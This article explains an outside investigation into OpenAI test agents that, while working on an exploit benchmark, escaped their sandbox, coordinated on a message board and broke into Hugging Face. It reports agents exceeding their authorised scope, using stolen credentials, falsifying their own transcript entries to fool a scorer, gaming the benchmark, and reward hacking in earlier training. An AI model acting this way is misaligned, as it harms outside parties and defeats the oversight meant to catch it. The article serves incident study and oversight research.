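In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts. The researchers had logs, execution traces and raw chains of thought, but they could not use counterfactual replay.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software. Each task specifies a flaw in a target program, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents in sandboxes, which were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities.

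All the agents could install software through the same internal server. On 8 July some of them began using it to leave messages for one another, and they found a way to reach the internet through it. On 10 July one agent found access keys of Hugging Face users exposed online and posted them for the others. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they eventually downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its systems.

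### Seven questions and six days

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the outside researchers' findings. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

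| Question | METR's answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what was their status? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model (about 5%) |
| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with orders to use only the specified flaw |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | They set up a message board and began looking for ways to cheat on 8 July, and attacked Hugging Face from 11 July |
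| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them, and they often wrote that the attack was out of scope |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They tried to fool automatic checks, but rarely people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in projects that involved hundreds of agents |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because it contained tasks that no agent could solve as intended |

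The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, one person reading full-time would need about 65 years to finish them. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and spent about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided.

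### Linking messages to their writers

The message board was a log of short entries full of abbreviations, and the names on them could have been false. The researchers therefore searched the agents' transcripts for the action that wrote each message and for the points where other agents read it. Each match is a data link between two agents' traces, and it lets an investigator read why one agent sent a message and what another did after reading it.

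These links showed that one agent sent hundreds of assignments and that other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the first agent.

The links also show that it would be hard to name a decisive step. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board late on 8 July. About five hours earlier, other agents had set up a different board without PHASEONE10841's knowledge. If PHASEONE10841 had never posted, the agents might have gathered on the earlier board and attacked Hugging Face anyway. This is the same preemption problem as in the example of the two notes, but it involves hundreds of agents.

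### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. But agents often saw the time while they worked, for example in a web server's response. METR used these moments as fixed points and estimated the times between them by counting entries. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 of its transcript and 14:30 at entry 160. Entry 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:10.

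To check the method, METR hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These tests overrepresent stretches in which the agents saw the time often. An estimate can be hours off where the agents rarely saw the time, and the worst error in the tests was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

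That is good enough to put the phases of the attack in order, but not always to establish which agent copied which. For instance, three agents seem to have altered their own records earlier than the agent whose method later spread to the others. METR can't rule out that wrong timestamps explain this.

### Estimating what was missing

To check how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For another six it found the probable writer but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing, and for the last one it found neither.

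METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because the 95% interval for 99 successes out of 100 starts at about 94.6%. The interval for the second claim runs from about 86% to 97%, although a separate estimate of the activity lost when agents' environments reset agrees with METR's figure.

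A sample from the main board also can't show how much the agents communicated elsewhere. METR found that they used other channels, including files on outside services, but thinks these carried only a small share of the relevant messages.

### Why 285 selected transcripts were not enough

On the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This method selects runs by their outcome, so it favours agents that took part in the attack and leaves out many that shaped the events before it.

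METR discovered the gap with an earlier sample of 100 messages. Fifteen of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The new set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the main board's address.

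The new set changed the findings. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a large project, but learned that it was part of an agent's name. They also discovered that some agents had altered entries in their own transcripts. And they could calculate what share of the agents on the board had joined the attack, which a set chosen for signs of the attack could not show. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

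The same mistake is easy to make in the invented case. Suppose the software company has records of 400 maintenance runs, and its engineers read only the ten in which the agent deleted a live database. The agent had read an outdated note in all ten, so the notes look like a sufficient explanation. A search of all 400 runs might find 90 more in which the agent read an outdated note and did no damage. The notes could still be a but-for cause of the ten deletions, but the engineers would also have to explain why the other 90 runs caused no damage.

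### Tasks that could not be solved

Both reports trace the agents' behaviour to tasks that had no intended solution. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of its tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had ever answered correctly was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had.

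Such a large difference is strong evidence that the unsolvable tasks mattered. But agents also tend to spend longer on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. To separate the two influences, investigators would have to run agents on solvable tasks for equally long and count how many started looking for a way out.

### A false belief about the scorer

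Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood, that within four hours the agents could cheat on any task in the ExploitGym benchmark. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right one.

The agents did not just submit the flags they had calculated, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks their answers, would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so submitting the flags would have earned them a perfect score. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to alter records of what they had done, and others tried to replace the target programs with easier ones. The attack on Hugging Face grew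 out of these efforts.

The evidence for this belief is good. The belief appears in many agents' reasoning and messages, and it explains behaviour that otherwise makes little sense, such as warning newcomers not to look at their own flags. As in the invented case, a document that didn't match the real system misled the agents.

The agents' doubt that a flag alone would pass was probably a but-for cause of the attack for many of them, since an agent that expected its flag to pass would have had little reason to study the scorer. Investigators could test this with counterfactual replay, by adding a line to the context stating that only the flag counts. Such a line might have prevented the attack, but it would also have made cheating easier.

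### The scorer or the answers

METR's most disputed finding concerns what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason they gave:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
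| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting their target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to show which motive was the main one. When the analysts had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. METR did not check these labels carefully and calls the two motives hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had treated that other agent.

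OpenAI describes the motive differently. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had sought test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Its August report draws on METR's work but still describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. It mentions their attempts to fool the evaluator, but not as a reason for the attack.

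METR's explanation fits the circumstances better. Agents that could already calculate their flags had no need to steal them. A complete solution using the specified flaw would still have helped them, because it would have passed the check they expected, but many agents were confident that no such solution existed for their task. Some agents were probably trying to steal solutions, but more were trying to understand the scorer.

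The best fix depends on why the agents break in. If they do it to steal answers, a developer can keep the answers out of reach. If they do it because they misunderstand how they will be scored, removing the unsolvable tasks and explaining the scoring would help more.

### What the agents recognised

The transcripts also contain damaging statements that carry weight as evidence. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, though it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

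Under Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the agents' mistake about the scorer was a failure of understanding, and their attack on a company they knew to be out of bounds was a failure of decision-making. A clearer description of the scoring would address only the first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

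A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### Training and missed warnings

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI investigated that question itself by searching the reasoning from earlier training runs. In one example, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received a reward for its answer.

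OpenAI also tracked how often such behaviour occurred. In one of the training runs behind the internal research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this developed from training in which agents had a proper tool for working together and earned rewards for using it well.

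The rewarded examples and the rising rate make this explanation plausible, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the rewarded episodes, or give rates for a comparable model that lacked the collaboration training.

OpenAI also tested how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. Using the scaffolding and system prompt from its commercial products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the bare test setup contributed a great deal to the incident. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model it tested. It also changed the scaffolding and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

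OpenAI's report also helps explain why nothing stopped the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a day before agents started the new message boards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings. METR had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI and the advisers it engaged.

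### A model nobody could question

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the internal research model, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. That was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company. It also meant that METR could not rerun about 95% of the agents. METR could read that an agent expected the scorer to check its transcript, but it couldn't change that expectation and count how many agents still joined the attack.

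GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part, was still available but could not replace the other model. OpenAI kept that model's weights in restricted storage, so a replay in a secure environment may still be technically possible.

The transcripts also don't show why many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which. It therefore can't tell whether the agents' plan to fool the scorer would have worked.

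### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained entries that an agent had deliberately falsified. These entries showed a different command from the one that ran, or a result that the command had not produced. One agent ran a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST".

All the falsified entries METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. In every case METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Many agents tried to remove earlier entries, but METR found no sign that any succeeded. METR expects the true share of altered transcripts to be somewhat higher than it found, because its search missed some cases it knew about from elsewhere.

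OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors use a different record. However, METR guesses that a model checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR received, and neither report resolves the discrepancy.

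A hash chain would not have detected these entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them. The message board is a second source, but agents could have altered it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had gained administrator access to its server by 19 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents made any change that matters, but can't rule it out.

### AI systems as analysts

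The AI analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. They produced well over a thousand pages, more than the researchers could check. One analyst overlooked a large part of the data for a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts' judgement was also a problem. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analyst that summarised this episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the agent look too bad, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It warns that the examples in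 its report may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or may make their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

The investigation also had what might be called a conflict of interest, because some of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and had knowingly worked with other agents on forbidden activity. METR didn't notice any analyst lying, but isn't confident that it would have.

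Even so, METR believes that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI analysts, and the volume of text makes that hard to dispute. Future investigators could reduce the risk by using models from a second developer. They could also hide some known cases among the transcripts and count how many the analysts find. METR's search for falsified entries became an unplanned test of this kind when it missed those of PHASEONE10841.

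### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI had considerable influence over the investigation of its own conduct. It set the dates the investigation covered, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked METR to analyze only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

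METR answers some of these concerns. It took no payment, but it accepts free credits from companies as a matter of policy. It states at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The researchers also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text. They stand by their substantive claims.

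The coverage check is the most convincing answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. It exposed a serious gap in the first set of transcripts and led OpenAI to provide a better set. But OpenAI also supplied the messages for that check, and no sampling method can recover a period that the agreement excluded. Hugging Face's records offer some outside confirmation, since its date for cutting off the agents matches the transcripts.

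### What a fuller investigation would need

On 28 July, the day before it agreed on the seven questions with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of AI behaviour after an incident. Six of the questions have close counterparts in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the other one, about the benchmark. The agreement left out three of the proposal's topics.

One question was whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. To find out, investigators need records from many other evaluations and training runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in July 2026, and in September it issued an alignment assessment of four incidents, which METR agreed to investigate. A search that large can reveal similar cases that nobody had noticed, but its results depend on the search criteria, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts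 did.

METR had also proposed asking whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. To find out, investigators would have to run the same model in new situations, because transcripts only show what the agents did. The developer would therefore have to keep the model available in a secure environment instead of cutting off all access.

The remaining topic was how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it. To study this, outsiders would need the checkpoints, training data, rewards and enough computing power to retrain at least part of the model.
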